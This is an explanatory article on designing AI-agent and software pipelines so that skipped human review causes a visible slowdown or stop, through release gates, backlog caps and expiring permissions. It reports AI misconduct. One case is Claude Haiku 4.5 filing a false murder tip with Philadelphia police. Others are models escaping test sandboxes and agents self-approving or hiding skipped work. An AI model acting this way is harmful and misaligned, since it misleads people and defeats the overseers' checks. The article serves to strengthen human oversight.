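# Forcing functions for human review: making an automated pipeline visibly degrade when nobody checks its output

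## What does it mean for a pipeline to degrade visibly when review is skipped?

An automated pipeline is a chain of steps that produces something and puts it to use without a person carrying out each step. Software companies have used pipelines for decades to test new code and install it on their servers. AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) now also write much of the code, and agents in other pipelines run experiments or carry out tasks on web pages. A person is usually supposed to check the work somewhere in the chain. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and deployment guidelines commonly call for a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of review, Naito (2026) points out that such provisions assume reviewers have enough capacity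 to scrutinise what they approve.

An automated pipeline can run without human review. If reviewers stop reading, everything still ships, often a little faster than before, whereas a broken test server blocks shipping until somebody fixes it. A forcing function is a constraint that prevents the next step until someone has done a required earlier one. Applied to review, it makes the pipeline stop, slow down or lose some of its permissions when people have not looked at what it has already produced.

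### A pipeline that outruns its reviewers

Suppose a company's AI agents make 120 code changes a day, and each change goes live at once. Two people review the changes afterwards, but together they can review only 80 a day, so 40 a day go unread. After 30 days, 3,600 changes have gone live and 1,200 of them are unreviewed.

The company's managers would normally see that the pipeline ships a steady 120 changes a day, that the two reviewers are fully occupied and complete a steady 80 reviews a day, and that they find about the same number of faults every week. The 1,200 unreviewed changes don't affect any of these figures. Review coverage, the share of output that a person has reviewed, is two thirds, but someone would have to go out of their way to calculate it. The pipeline would still ship 120 changes a day if one reviewer moved to another team and coverage fell to a third, or if both reviewers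 left.

This is silent degradation. The loss is mostly of knowledge, since the unread changes may be as good as the read ones but nobody can tell, and any faults they contain stay in service. Degradation is visible when skipping review also reduces something people can see, such as the pipeline's releases, volume or permissions. One way to compare designs is by their time to visible loss, which runs from the last completed review until the pipeline's output or permissions measurably fall. The example has no such time, because both reviewers could leave in June and the graph would look the same in December.

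### Norman's forcing functions

The idea of a forcing function comes from the design of physical objects. Donald Norman set it out in *The Design of Everyday Things*, a widely taught book on how the design of everyday objects causes or prevents human error. *Knowing What To Do*, Guarnera's (2025) lecture slides on the book, describes forcing functions as an extreme form of physical constraint, in which failure at any stage prevents the stages that follow. Norman distinguished three kinds, which Wan and Bolton summarise in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*.

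An interlock forces operations to happen in the proper order. For example, a microwave oven will not run until someone closes the door. A lock-in prevents anyone from stopping an operation too early. Lockton's *Eight design patterns for errorproofing* gives the example of adverts that viewers cannot skip before the film on a DVD. A lockout keeps people away from a dangerous place or blocks a particular action. Lockton's example is a website that disables the right mouse button to stop visitors from saving its images.

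Each has a counterpart in review. An interlock would hold back a change until a person had read it. A lock-in would keep the review screen open until the reviewer had gone through every file. A lockout would bar the agents from the live servers once too much unread work had piled up.

Wan and Bolton, two systems engineers, worked out which kind suits which error. For a skipped step, they block whatever action would come straight after it. They make an exception for the last step of a task, because there may be nothing after it to block. People can skip a last step because they already have what they came for. Cash machines return the card before paying out for this reason, since customers who already hold their money are likelier to leave without the card. Review in the running example is also a last step, because the change is already live and the feature works before anyone reads the change.

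Wan and Bolton propose reordering the task so that it cannot be completed without the neglected step. For a pipeline, that would mean reviewing changes before they are released. But because a pipeline runs repeatedly, it also has an option that a one-off task lacks. Monday's changes can be reviewed after they are released, as long as the review happens before Tuesday's release.

### The four parts of a forcing function for review

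A forcing function for a pipeline is more complicated than one for an oven door. A simple switch can detect whether a door is open, but it is harder to detect whether a person has reviewed something. A working design needs a trustworthy record of review, a trigger, a loss that someone notices, and a way to restore normal running.

The record has to show who reviewed which version of which change, and when. It is trustworthy only if the pipeline cannot write to it. An agent that can mark its own changes as reviewed will eventually do so, perhaps only because the mark was the last obstacle to finishing a task, and then the missing review never triggers any degradation downstream. Even a sound record shows only that a person approved a change, not that they read it.

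The trigger is a condition that software computes from the record, based on the number of unreviewed changes, the age of the oldest one, or a date. It has to respond to the absence of review. A rule that stops releases when somebody reports that review has stopped will fail, because it relies on the same attention that has lapsed. If the company in the example had set a limit of 200 unreviewed changes, its backlog would have reached that limit at the end of the fifth day, or passed it on the second day with both reviewers away.

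The loss that follows must be large enough to notice and must fall on someone who can do something about it. If the daily count of changes normally varies between 100 and 140, people will notice a drop to zero but not a drop to 115. Who bears the loss matters as much as its size, because a stop that delays only a monthly report few people open could last for weeks without anyone asking why.

Restoring normal operation should require the overdue review and little else. If the quickest way to end a stop is to approve 200 changes with one click, the design forces people to click without making them review anything. The review also has to be short enough that people will do it. The company's two reviewers, who together check 80 changes a day, can clear a backlog of 200 in two and a half days. Had the company let the backlog grow to 1,200 before stopping, they would need 15 working days, with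 nothing shipping in the meantime, and most managers would probably turn the mechanism off rather than wait.

### Hard cases

A reminder is not a forcing function, however often it arrives. A weekly email telling reviewers that 1,200 changes are waiting has a record behind it and a trigger of sorts, but no loss, because the reviewers can delete the email and the pipeline keeps running. Lockton makes the same distinction between a seatbelt warning light, which a driver can ignore, and an interlock that keeps the engine from starting until the driver buckles up.

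A dashboard that shows review coverage in large red figures comes closer. Wan and Bolton would count it as a forcing function, because their taxonomy includes "soft" forcing functions, such as warning signs and information displays, which inform or train people without preventing anything. That definition is too broad for review, because a dashboard works only while somebody looks at it, and people have stopped looking. If a manager watches the figures and halts releases when they turn red, the manager is the forcing function, and a busy manager can stop checking just as a reviewer can.

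A check is most likely to mislead an auditor when the person whose work it covers can switch it off. Code-hosting platforms can refuse a change until a second person has approved it, and a company with that setting turned on appears to have all four parts. But if the person who wrote the change can also turn the setting off, the check holds only when there is no hurry. Before a deadline, it is just a reminder that the author can dismiss, though it still binds colleagues who lack the right to disable it. Guarnera warns that forcing functions need careful use because they annoy people and provoke attempts to get round them, and Lockton notes that seatbelt interlocks were very unpopular with drivers. It is therefore best to decide who can disable a check before deadline pressure arises. Most serious designs should include an emergency route that leaves a record and needs a second person's consent,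 so that the author can't bypass the check alone.

The last example is the digital certificate that a website uses to prove its identity to browsers. Each certificate has an end date, after which browsers warn visitors away. This is an excellent trigger, and worth copying, because it stops normal service when nobody acts. The loss is public and immediate, and renewal reverses it. But expiry forces only renewal, and scripts now commonly renew certificates every few months, so a site can run for years without anyone checking it. Expiry becomes a forcing function for review when renewal requires a completed review. Permissions for AI agents can work this way, lapsing unless someone completes a review.

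### Why lapses go unnoticed

Skipping a review saves time immediately. In the running example, if a review takes 12 minutes and each reviewer works an eight-hour day, the 40 changes that go unread each day save the company a full day of one reviewer's work. The harm comes later, with nothing to mark it as the result of a skipped review. A fault in an unread change may surface after three months and several thousand further changes, and whoever repairs it will have little reason to ask whether anybody read the original. Some faults never surface, or they harm somebody other than the company.

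Lapses in review are also hard to notice because the organisation sees only the errors that someone detects. Naito writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, V × L is 120 × 12, or 1,440 minutes a day, but C is only 960. When the condition fails, reviewers skip some outputs or read each one less thoroughly, and either way the probability d of detecting a given error falls. If a fraction p of outputs contains an error, the organisation observes Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d).

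In a hypothetical company, agents make 120 changes a day and two reviewers read 80 of them. If 5% of changes are faulty and the reviewers find half the faults in what they read, then six changes a day are faulty, four of those are among the 80 reviewed, and the reviewers find two. The other four faults stay in service. Now the company doubles its agents' output to 240 changes a day and keeps the same two reviewers. Twelve changes are faulty, but the 80 reviewed still contain only four of them and the reviewers still find two, so ten faults a day stay in service. The company's records show two faults a day both before and after the increase. Because it ships twice as many changes, its recorded fault rate has halved, which makes the agents appear to have improved.

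Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured these quantities for an agent pipeline. Naito does cite related evidence from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. Less review therefore raised measured output. Naito's theory is also about institutions such as courts and journals, which cannot control how much the public submits. A company can control how much its own agents submit, so it can use a kind of forcing function that a patent office would struggle to adopt.

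### How fast volume grows

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. That caveat matters much less for review, since there are still eight times as many lines to read, whatever their quality.

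An eightfold rise over roughly two years averages one doubling every eight months, though Anthropic's own growth was uneven and steepened in 2026. If a company growing steadily at that average rate doubled its reviewing staff, then within eight months each reviewer would have as much work as before. The growth extends beyond AI developers. Anthropic reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion code commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026.

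Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and in a retrospective test the company found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, but the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds. The article doesn't say how much of the merged code a person reads. Still, the reported bottleneck is mildly reassuring because it suggests that some work has to wait for review. In the running example, the reviewers are just as overloaded, but nobody would call them a bottleneck because nothing waits for them.

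OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans'. OpenAI describes its measurement efforts as preliminary. The figure also counts running time, not output, so it doesn't show how much people have to read. An agent can run all afternoon and produce ten lines. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the company's users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over parallel agents. Nobody can follow that much work in a day, but such a user can look at the results or at a selection of steps.

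Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But intervening to get a task finished serves a different purpose from checking the finished work, and people can keep intervening often even as they review less.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to have seen someone in the area who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade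 it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had been unaware of it until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and the similar cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

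The discovery came from a search that began for another reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Later that month, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own evaluations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The search concentrated at first on cybersecurity tests that were meant to have no internet connection, and Anthropic later widened it to tests that use live websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese trade report.

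These accounts establish that there was a retrospective search, but not that anyone was due to read this run in July and failed to. The case therefore shows late discovery but does not prove that review was skipped. The pipeline's behaviour in the meantime is still instructive. The police statement in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) says that Anthropic ended the automated testing process after discovering the incident and added a validation step for future tests. That wording implies that the process had stayed in service until then, and the false tip had not slowed it down during those ten weeks.

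People could hardly have read every transcript. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate inquiry into those incidents, in which the company first had agents search about 141,000 transcripts and later found that the search had missed a relevant set. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with a simple filter for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years.

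A forcing function would not have guaranteed an earlier discovery. If each batch of test runs could start only after a person had read 5% of the previous batch, the Philadelphia run would have had a one in twenty chance of being read. But a reader might have noticed that the model could submit forms on real websites, which was more common and just as revealing, and the instructions could have changed before July. This is a guess about runs whose contents are mostly not public.

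The Philadelphia police require a person to review and vet every tip before any investigator follows it up, according to a department spokesperson quoted in PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case to Philly* (2026). The spam folder caught this tip first, but it would otherwise have waited for a person to review it. Anthropic added a comparable condition to its own pipeline only in October, twelve weeks after the tip was sent. ITmedia reports that the company decided to cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

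## How can a pipeline be made to stop until earlier output has been reviewed?

A release gate is a step that holds output back until a specified condition is met, in this case a human review. A company can make each change wait for its own review, or it can hold the next batch of changes until people have reviewed the last batch or a sample of it. Both designs stop the pipeline when review stops, but they differ in how much they delay output and which faults they let through.

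### Holding each change for its own review

A gate on the item moves every change through a few states:

| State of the change | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A reviewer approves this version | Approved |
| Waiting | A reviewer rejects it | Refused |
| Waiting | The time limit passes without an answer | Refused |
| Approved | A person or an agent alters the change | Waiting |
| Approved | The pipeline releases the approved version | Live |

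In the running example, this gate cuts releases from 120 a day to 80 at most. Managers will notice quickly, because a third of the agents' work no longer reaches customers. Releases fall to 40 a day if one reviewer moves to another team, and to zero if both leave.

The number of faults that stay in service also falls, from four a day to two. Two of the original four were in changes that nobody read, and those changes no longer go live. Reviewers still overlook the other two.

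The drawback is that the review queue grows by 40 changes a day. After 30 days, 1,200 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 days for review. The original pipeline left just as many unread, but those were already live, and no queue showed how many there were. A company that sees the queue can hire reviewers or have its agents produce less. If it does neither, many of the waiting changes will no longer fit the surrounding code by the time anyone reads them.

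### Holding the next batch until people have reviewed the last one

A gate on past output has only two states, and they belong to the gate, not to any one change:

| State of the gate | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The pipeline releases a batch, and the gate picks a random sample of it for review | Closed |
| Closed | Reviewers finish the sample, and someone fixes or withdraws every faulty change they found | Open |
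| Closed | Nobody reviews anything | Closed |

Suppose the company releases its changes in batches of 120, at most one batch a day. If the reviewers must read the whole batch, they take a day and a half, and the pipeline averages 80 changes a day, as it would with a gate on each item. If they must read only a random 60 changes from each batch, they finish in three quarters of a day and the pipeline keeps its full pace. If one reviewer then leaves, the other needs a day and a half to read the sample, so releases drop to 80 changes a day. If both leave, one more batch may go out before the pipeline stops. The time to visible loss is about two days.

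This gate is weaker at catching faults. Each batch goes live before anyone reads it. A sample of 60 contains three faulty changes on average, and the reviewers find one or two of them, so about 4.5 of the six faults in each batch stay in service. That is slightly more than the four a day that stayed in service in the original pipeline, where the reviewers read 80 changes. The company has given up a little coverage in exchange for a pipeline that cannot run for long without its reviewers. A sample of 80 would restore the coverage but leave the reviewers no spare time, so a single day's illness would delay a release.

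The gate should reopen once reviewers have finished the sample and somebody has dealt with what they found. Requiring a sample with no faults would keep it closed too often. If 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers find half of those, the chance of finding nothing in 60 changes is 0.975 to the power of 60, or about 22%, so the gate would stay closed after nearly four batches in five. Software that the agents cannot influence should select the sample, and only after the batch has gone out. Otherwise, the changes that people read may be the tidiest ones.

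The right design depends mostly on whether the company can undo the output. A gate on past output would have acted only after the false tip had reached the Philadelphia police. FloQast sells accounting software in which AI agents prepare entries for a company's books, and its *Human Review* advises customers to place the review step immediately before anything consequential, such as posting an entry. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives similar advice in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own and tell an operator about medium-risk ones, but need a person's approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. The two gates also work well together. The company in the example could hold the ten changes a day that touch payments for individual review and sample the other 110.

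### Tying the approval to one version

An approval should cover only what the reviewer read. If an agent can add ten lines after the approval and still release the change, those lines go live unreviewed. In *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, the Open Source Security Foundation warns that a developer may introduce an ordinary bug after approval, or an attacker may wait for the approval and insert dangerous code just before the merge.

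GitHub has an optional setting that prevents code from being merged if it changed after a reviewer approved it. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the platform stores the exact differences the reviewer approved. If those differences later change, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale and blocks the merge until someone approves the change again. This can happen even when nobody has edited the proposed change, because a colleague's work that merges first may alter what the change does to the shared code.

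GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) closed some gaps in its approval rules. GitHub extended its dismissal of approvals to cases where the common starting point of the change and the main code shifts. It also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests. Before that, code could reach a protected branch without any approved pull request.

Lapsed approvals create extra work for reviewers. If a quarter of the changes in the running example lose their approval once, each change needs 1.25 reviews on average, and the two reviewers clear 64 changes a day instead of 80. GitHub offers a less strict setting that keeps earlier approvals as long as someone other than the author of the latest edit approves that edit. But it says dismissing all earlier approvals is safer for anyone worried about unapproved content slipping into an approved change. An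 agent can push a new version within seconds of an approval, so the stricter setting is probably worth the extra reviews in most agent pipelines.

### Keeping the pipeline away from its own record

Common tools often let a pipeline write to its own review record by default. For example, many companies run their automated tests and releases on GitHub Actions, whose workflows could approve changes, and these approvals counted towards the number a company required. A user could therefore have a workflow approve a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, but left the old behaviour on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

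Status checks, the pass or fail marks that programs attach to a change, have a similar weakness, because any person or program with write access can set them unless the company accepts them from only one named application. Coding agents usually need write access, so a company that records human review as a status check has to name that application, or its agents will be able to mark their own changes as reviewed.

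OpenAI's toolkit for building agents leaves the approval record entirely to the customer. *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that pauses before a sensitive action until the customer's application passes back an approval or a rejection, which may come from a person or an automated policy. The guide's sample program prints a notice that the action requires approval, then approves it on the next line without asking anyone. The sample is only a demonstration, and a real application would presumably have a person decide, but a pipeline that copied the sample would approve sensitive actions without any human review.

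A stronger protection is to withhold the credentials a job needs to release its output. GitHub lets companies store the passwords and keys for their live servers in a protected environment, and GitHub's *Deployments and environments* says a job cannot read them until a required reviewer approves it. Even an agent that ignored its instructions would not have the keys before approval. The protection is weaker for jobs on a company's own machines, which GitHub says do not run in an isolated container.

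By default, a listed reviewer in the same system can approve a deployment they started themselves. Administrators can also bypass the rules altogether, so an agent that runs under an administrator's account may be able to do the same. The company can change its settings to forbid both self-review and administrator bypass.

### Treating missing evidence as a failure

Gates often fail because software reads the absence of a bad result as a good one. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate built to avoid this. Their employer, an Italian IT consulting firm, uses it to decide whether clients should release new versions of systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. The gate runs a set of checks on each test case. Every check has a mode, which is "observe", "review" or "block", and a fixed list of critical checks, such as those for leaked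 personal data, always blocks. The rule for one case takes the first line that applies:

1. If no check produced a result, the case is *not evaluable*.
2. If a blocking or critical check failed, the decision is *block*.
3. If any other check failed, apart from those in "observe" mode, the decision is *manual review*.
4. Otherwise, the decision is *promote*.

The gate then combines the results for each case into a decision about the whole version. If any case is blocked, the version is blocked. If none of the cases is evaluable, the version is not evaluable either. Otherwise, the version goes to manual review if any case needs manual review or is not evaluable. The gate promotes a version only when every case qualifies for promotion, so a version with 199 good cases and one without results still goes to a person. Zeloni and colleagues call this property "no implicit pass".

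The four lines do not guarantee that property by themselves. If nine checks pass and a tenth crashes without leaving a trace, the first line does not apply, because nine results exist, and the case goes through. The gate avoids this by making every safety rule produce a result, even when the rule times out. If the language model that grades the answers returns a malformed score, the gate records a failure and sends the case to manual review. A gate for human review should likewise start from a list of expected reviews and check for each one, since a search for rejections will find none if nobody has reviewed anything.

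Zeloni and colleagues simulated the gate's statistical comparison of old and new versions but did not test how the gate handles missing evidence. In the simulation, when the new version was truly worse by five percentage points, the stricter of two settings promoted it in 22% to 35% of trials, depending on the number of test cases, compared with 29% to 42% for a simple comparison of pass rates. The stricter setting also blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged versions or sent them to review, which is a lot of extra work for reviewers who are already short of time.

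In the experiment with grading models, a cheap model returned 1,200 perfectly formed assessments but separated supported from unsupported answers only a little better than chance, scoring 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A complete set of assessments can therefore still be nearly worthless as evidence. The firm now compares a grading model's scores with human labels before the scores can influence a decision. It repeats the comparison whenever the model changes, just as an approval covers only one version.

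On GitHub, a skipped check can either block a merge or let it through. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a filter skips a whole automated workflow, its required checks stay pending and block the merge. But if a condition skips a single job inside a workflow, the job reports success. For example, a company might have a job that looks for a human approval but runs only on changes labelled "needs review". If nobody adds the label, GitHub skips the job and records a success, and the change goes ahead without the approval check.

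CircleCI, another testing service, once planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. It decided instead not to report them at all, so that every required check must run and pass (*Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*).

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) goes further and accounts for every item by name. The project uses agents to translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into a language that a computer can check. Each theorem starts with the tag "unverified". To complete the verification stage, it must either be stamped "verified" or be listed in a file for human review, so an agent cannot quietly drop a difficult one. Mei and Douglas say one reason for these gates is that agents working alone may skip work and conceal its true status. Only a human expert can stamp a theorem that failed its checks, for example when the printed source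 contains a misprint.

### What tools do when nobody answers

Every gate needs a rule for silence. A gate that fails closed holds the output when no answer comes, and a gate that fails open lets it through. Only the first kind is a forcing function for review, because with the second kind the pipeline runs on as before when reviewers leave. The main release tools fail closed, though they differ in how long they wait:

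| Tool | What happens if nobody answers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CodePipeline | The approval step fails and the release stops | 7 days by default |
| GitHub deployment environments | The job fails | 30 days |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | The run stays paused | None stated |
| FloQast's accounting agents | The run stays paused | None stated |

CodePipeline, AWS's service for building and releasing software, treats an approval request that gets no response within seven days as a rejection, according to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*. AWS says customers can set the limit for each approval step anywhere from five minutes to 60 days. On GitHub, a job waiting for a required reviewer fails automatically after 30 days. GitHub also cancels any run after 35 days in total, including time spent waiting.

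GitHub also has a wait timer, which looks similar but fails open. It delays a job for up to 30 days and then lets it continue. People have time to object, but if nobody is there to do so, the release still goes out.

OpenAI's toolkit can store a paused run and resume it whenever the reviewer's decision arrives. For cybersecurity work, where an agent might attack the wrong machine, OpenAI advises customers to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". Customers have to build that rule themselves because the pause has no deadline.

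AWS warns against approval steps with no timeout or fallback, because agents then "stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable". It recommends monitoring the queue's length and setting timeouts that pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. The warning is sound, since a run that waits forever produces no error and may go unnoticed for weeks. But AWS does not define a safe default. Refusing the action is usually safe, but if a team under pressure decides that approving routine actions is safe too, those actions will go ahead unreviewed whenever nobody responds in time.

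A time limit can also hide a backlog. Suppose the running example uses a gate on each change with a seven-day limit, and the reviewers always take the oldest change first. The queue grows for three weeks until it reaches 840 changes, then stays at that length because 40 changes a day expire unread. A manager who watches only the length of the queue would conclude that the reviewers had caught up. The company should count expired requests separately and stop agents from resubmitting expired work automatically, because each new request restarts the clock.

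### Reviewed edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has used a gate of this kind, called Flagged Revisions, since 2008. It shows most readers the last reviewed version of an article and hides newer edits until a trusted volunteer approves them. The German edition adopted it first. After a year's trial, its members voted 905 to 362 to keep it (Tran, Take et al., 2024, *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*).

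German Wikipedia's reviewers have kept the backlog small. *Page review statistics* (2024) recorded 7,579 articles with edits awaiting review on 29 June 2024, or 0.26% of about 2.9 million. Reviewers checked half the edits by logged-out users within 30 minutes, and 95% within about three and a half days. The average wait was nearly 27 hours because a few edits waited far longer.

On the articles with pending edits that day, the oldest edit had waited an average of 12 days and 17 hours. This figure is higher partly because a snapshot overrepresents slow cases. An edit that waits a month appears in 30 daily counts, but one that waits half an hour will probably appear in none.

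The edition can keep up because it reviews only part of what people write. It had 22,025 users with reviewing rights, whose own edits need no approval. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) reports that editors become exempt automatically once they have made at least 300 edits, including at least 30 with comments. A company could exempt agents with a good record in the same way, but that record predicts an agent's future work less reliably if the company replaces the underlying model every few months.

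Other editions have struggled. Tran and colleagues collected waiting times from 11 editions and found a median of two hours in German and Polish, but almost two weeks (326 hours) in Russian and 27 days (648 hours) in Ukrainian. (They label these as waits on pages with pending edits, but the German edition's percentiles are for edits by people who have not logged in, so the figures probably describe those.) The English edition decided in 2009 that it had too few reviewers to cover every article, and it now applies the system mainly to pages that vandals attack often.

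Long review delays do more damage on Wikipedia than they would in a system that held each item separately, because an unreviewed edit also hides every later edit to the same article, whoever made it. One forgotten edit can therefore freeze the public version while editors keep updating the article. If the article is about a current event, the public version soon becomes useless.

Some smaller editions asked for the gate to fail open, showing readers the newest version by default with a notice that nobody has reviewed it, and the developers agreed. Tran and colleagues conclude that this removes almost all of the system's benefit, because vandalism is visible again, and gives established users even less reason to review. They base this on archived discussions and seven interviews, not on a comparison of how much people reviewed before and after. Still, their conclusion fits the idea that the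 hidden edits had been the main pressure to review.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, stopped introducing the system to new editions in 2017. There is only weak evidence that delays drive newcomers away, as many editors feared. Hungarian administrators temporarily switched the system off in 2017 and noticed no effect on how many users stayed. An earlier statistical study that Tran and colleagues cite found much less visible vandalism under the system and little sign of harm. One interviewee who worked on moderation tools asked colleagues why the Foundation had stopped introducing the system and found only a general feeling that it was bad.

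When Wikipedia holds edits for review, the delay mainly affects people who can't approve them. Newcomers wait for their edits to appear and readers see old text, while the volunteers who can approve the edits lose almost nothing by leaving them for another week.

### Incomplete records in American hospitals

American hospitals commonly have bylaws that suspend a doctor's right to admit new patients while too many of the doctor's past records are overdue. Federal rules require hospitals that treat Medicare patients to complete each medical record within 30 days of discharge, but doctors tend to put this paperwork off because the patient has gone home and the next one is waiting. The bylaws therefore tie new admissions to finishing old records. The suspension typically takes effect automatically and ends when the doctor completes the records. The doctor can keep treating current patients, and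 emergencies are usually exempt.

Suspending a doctor's right to admit patients until past records are signed is a well-chosen penalty. It stops new work without abandoning work in progress, and the doctor can end it in an evening. However, it only forces the doctor to complete the records and doesn't require a second person to review them. A doctor who signs 30 records in an hour can admit patients again whether or not the records are accurate.

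A software company could adapt the rule by linking each unreviewed change to the engineer who started the agent. An engineer with changes more than a week overdue for review could not start new agent runs, but runs already under way would finish. Engineers cannot review their own agents' changes, so each would have to find a colleague to do it, and that colleague would soon need a review in return.

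## How can a pipeline slow down or lose powers by degrees?

A release gate is either open or closed, so a review that comes a day late can stop a pipeline as completely as one that never comes. In more gradual designs, the pipeline loses more speed or powers as more review is neglected. A backlog cap limits how much unreviewed output may exist at once, which slows the pipeline to its reviewers' pace. An expiring permission lapses at a set time unless a completed review renews it, so agents lose their powers a few at a time. A company can also make its pipeline depend on something that only reviewers supply, such as corrections or priorities, but the resulting loss is often invisible.

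### Capping the backlog

Suppose the company in the running example still lets changes go live before anyone reads them, but allows no more than 200 unreviewed changes at a time. As before, the backlog grows by 40 a day, so it reaches the cap at the end of the fifth day. After that, the pipeline can release a change only when a reviewer finishes an older one. Output falls from 120 changes a day to 80, or to 40 if one reviewer moves to another team.

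If both reviewers stop working when the backlog is empty, the agents fill it in 200 ÷ 120 days (about 40 hours if they run day and night) and then release nothing. If the backlog is already full, releases stop at once.

Begeman (2026), in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, applies queueing theory to code review and recommends a hard limit on open pull requests (proposed code changes that have not yet merged). Begeman favors the limit largely because nobody has to forecast how much work will arrive. A limit on unreviewed changes that are already live needs no forecast either.

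A hard cap gives little warning, however. The pipeline in the example runs at full pace for five days and then loses a third of its output overnight. The company could instead let the agents run at full pace up to 100 unreviewed changes, then slow them linearly to zero at 200. The backlog would settle at about 133, where the agents release 80 changes a day, as many as the reviewers read. If both reviewers then left, the pace would drop to about 24 changes a day after one day and seven after two. Managers would have a day or so to act before the pipeline stops, but the rule is harder to explain than a hard cap to the people it affects.

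### How long changes wait

Little's law connects the size of a queue to the time that items spend in it:

N = λW

N is the average number of items in the queue, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per day, and W is the average number of days each one stays. The law holds for any stable queue, whatever the pattern of arrivals. With the backlog at its cap, N is 200 and λ is 80, so W is 2.5 days. Since the changes are already live, customers use a faulty change for an average of 2.5 days before anyone reads it.

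A company can therefore set the cap based on the longest delay it will tolerate. If it wants somebody to read each change within about a day, it needs a cap of about 80. But the cap alone does not guarantee that delay. If one reviewer leaves and the cap stays at 200, the average wait doubles to five days. A second limit, on the age of the oldest unreviewed change, would catch this.

Waits also depend on how close reviewers are to full load. Queueing theory has a simple formula for a single reviewer, when changes arrive at random and the time each review takes also varies at random. Call the number of changes the reviewer can read in a day μ (mu). A new change finds N others ahead of it on average and then needs its own review, so W = (N + 1)/μ. Replacing N with λW and rearranging gives:

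W = 1/(μ − λ)

The wait grows very quickly as the gap between capacity and arrivals closes. The figures in the table are calculated as if the company's two reviewers were one person who finished a change every six minutes, and as if changes arrived only during an eight-hour working day.

| Changes arriving per day | Share of review capacity in use | Average wait, including the review | Average number unreviewed |
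|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 60 | 75% | 24 minutes | 3 |
| 72 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 76 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 79 | 99% | 1 working day | 79 |

At 80 or more arrivals a day, the queue never reaches a stable length. Begeman applies the same formula to a team that can review ten changes a day. When AI tools raise its arrivals from 7 a day to 9.5, a 36% increase, the time in the queue rises from a third of a day to two days, and the number of open changes rises from about 2 to 19. Begeman suggests treating a sustained load above roughly 85% as an early warning. Load is measured against the hours people actually have for review, which may be only a few a week.

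One weakness of the cap is that reviewers never catch up, because every change they finish lets another in. If the company limited its agents to 72 changes a day, it would release eight fewer a day than under the cap, but the average wait would fall from 2.5 days to about an hour. A daily limit can't replace the cap, though, because the agents would keep releasing 72 changes a day after both reviewers had left. The company should probably use both, so that the daily limit keeps waits short and the cap stops the pipeline within three days if review stops.

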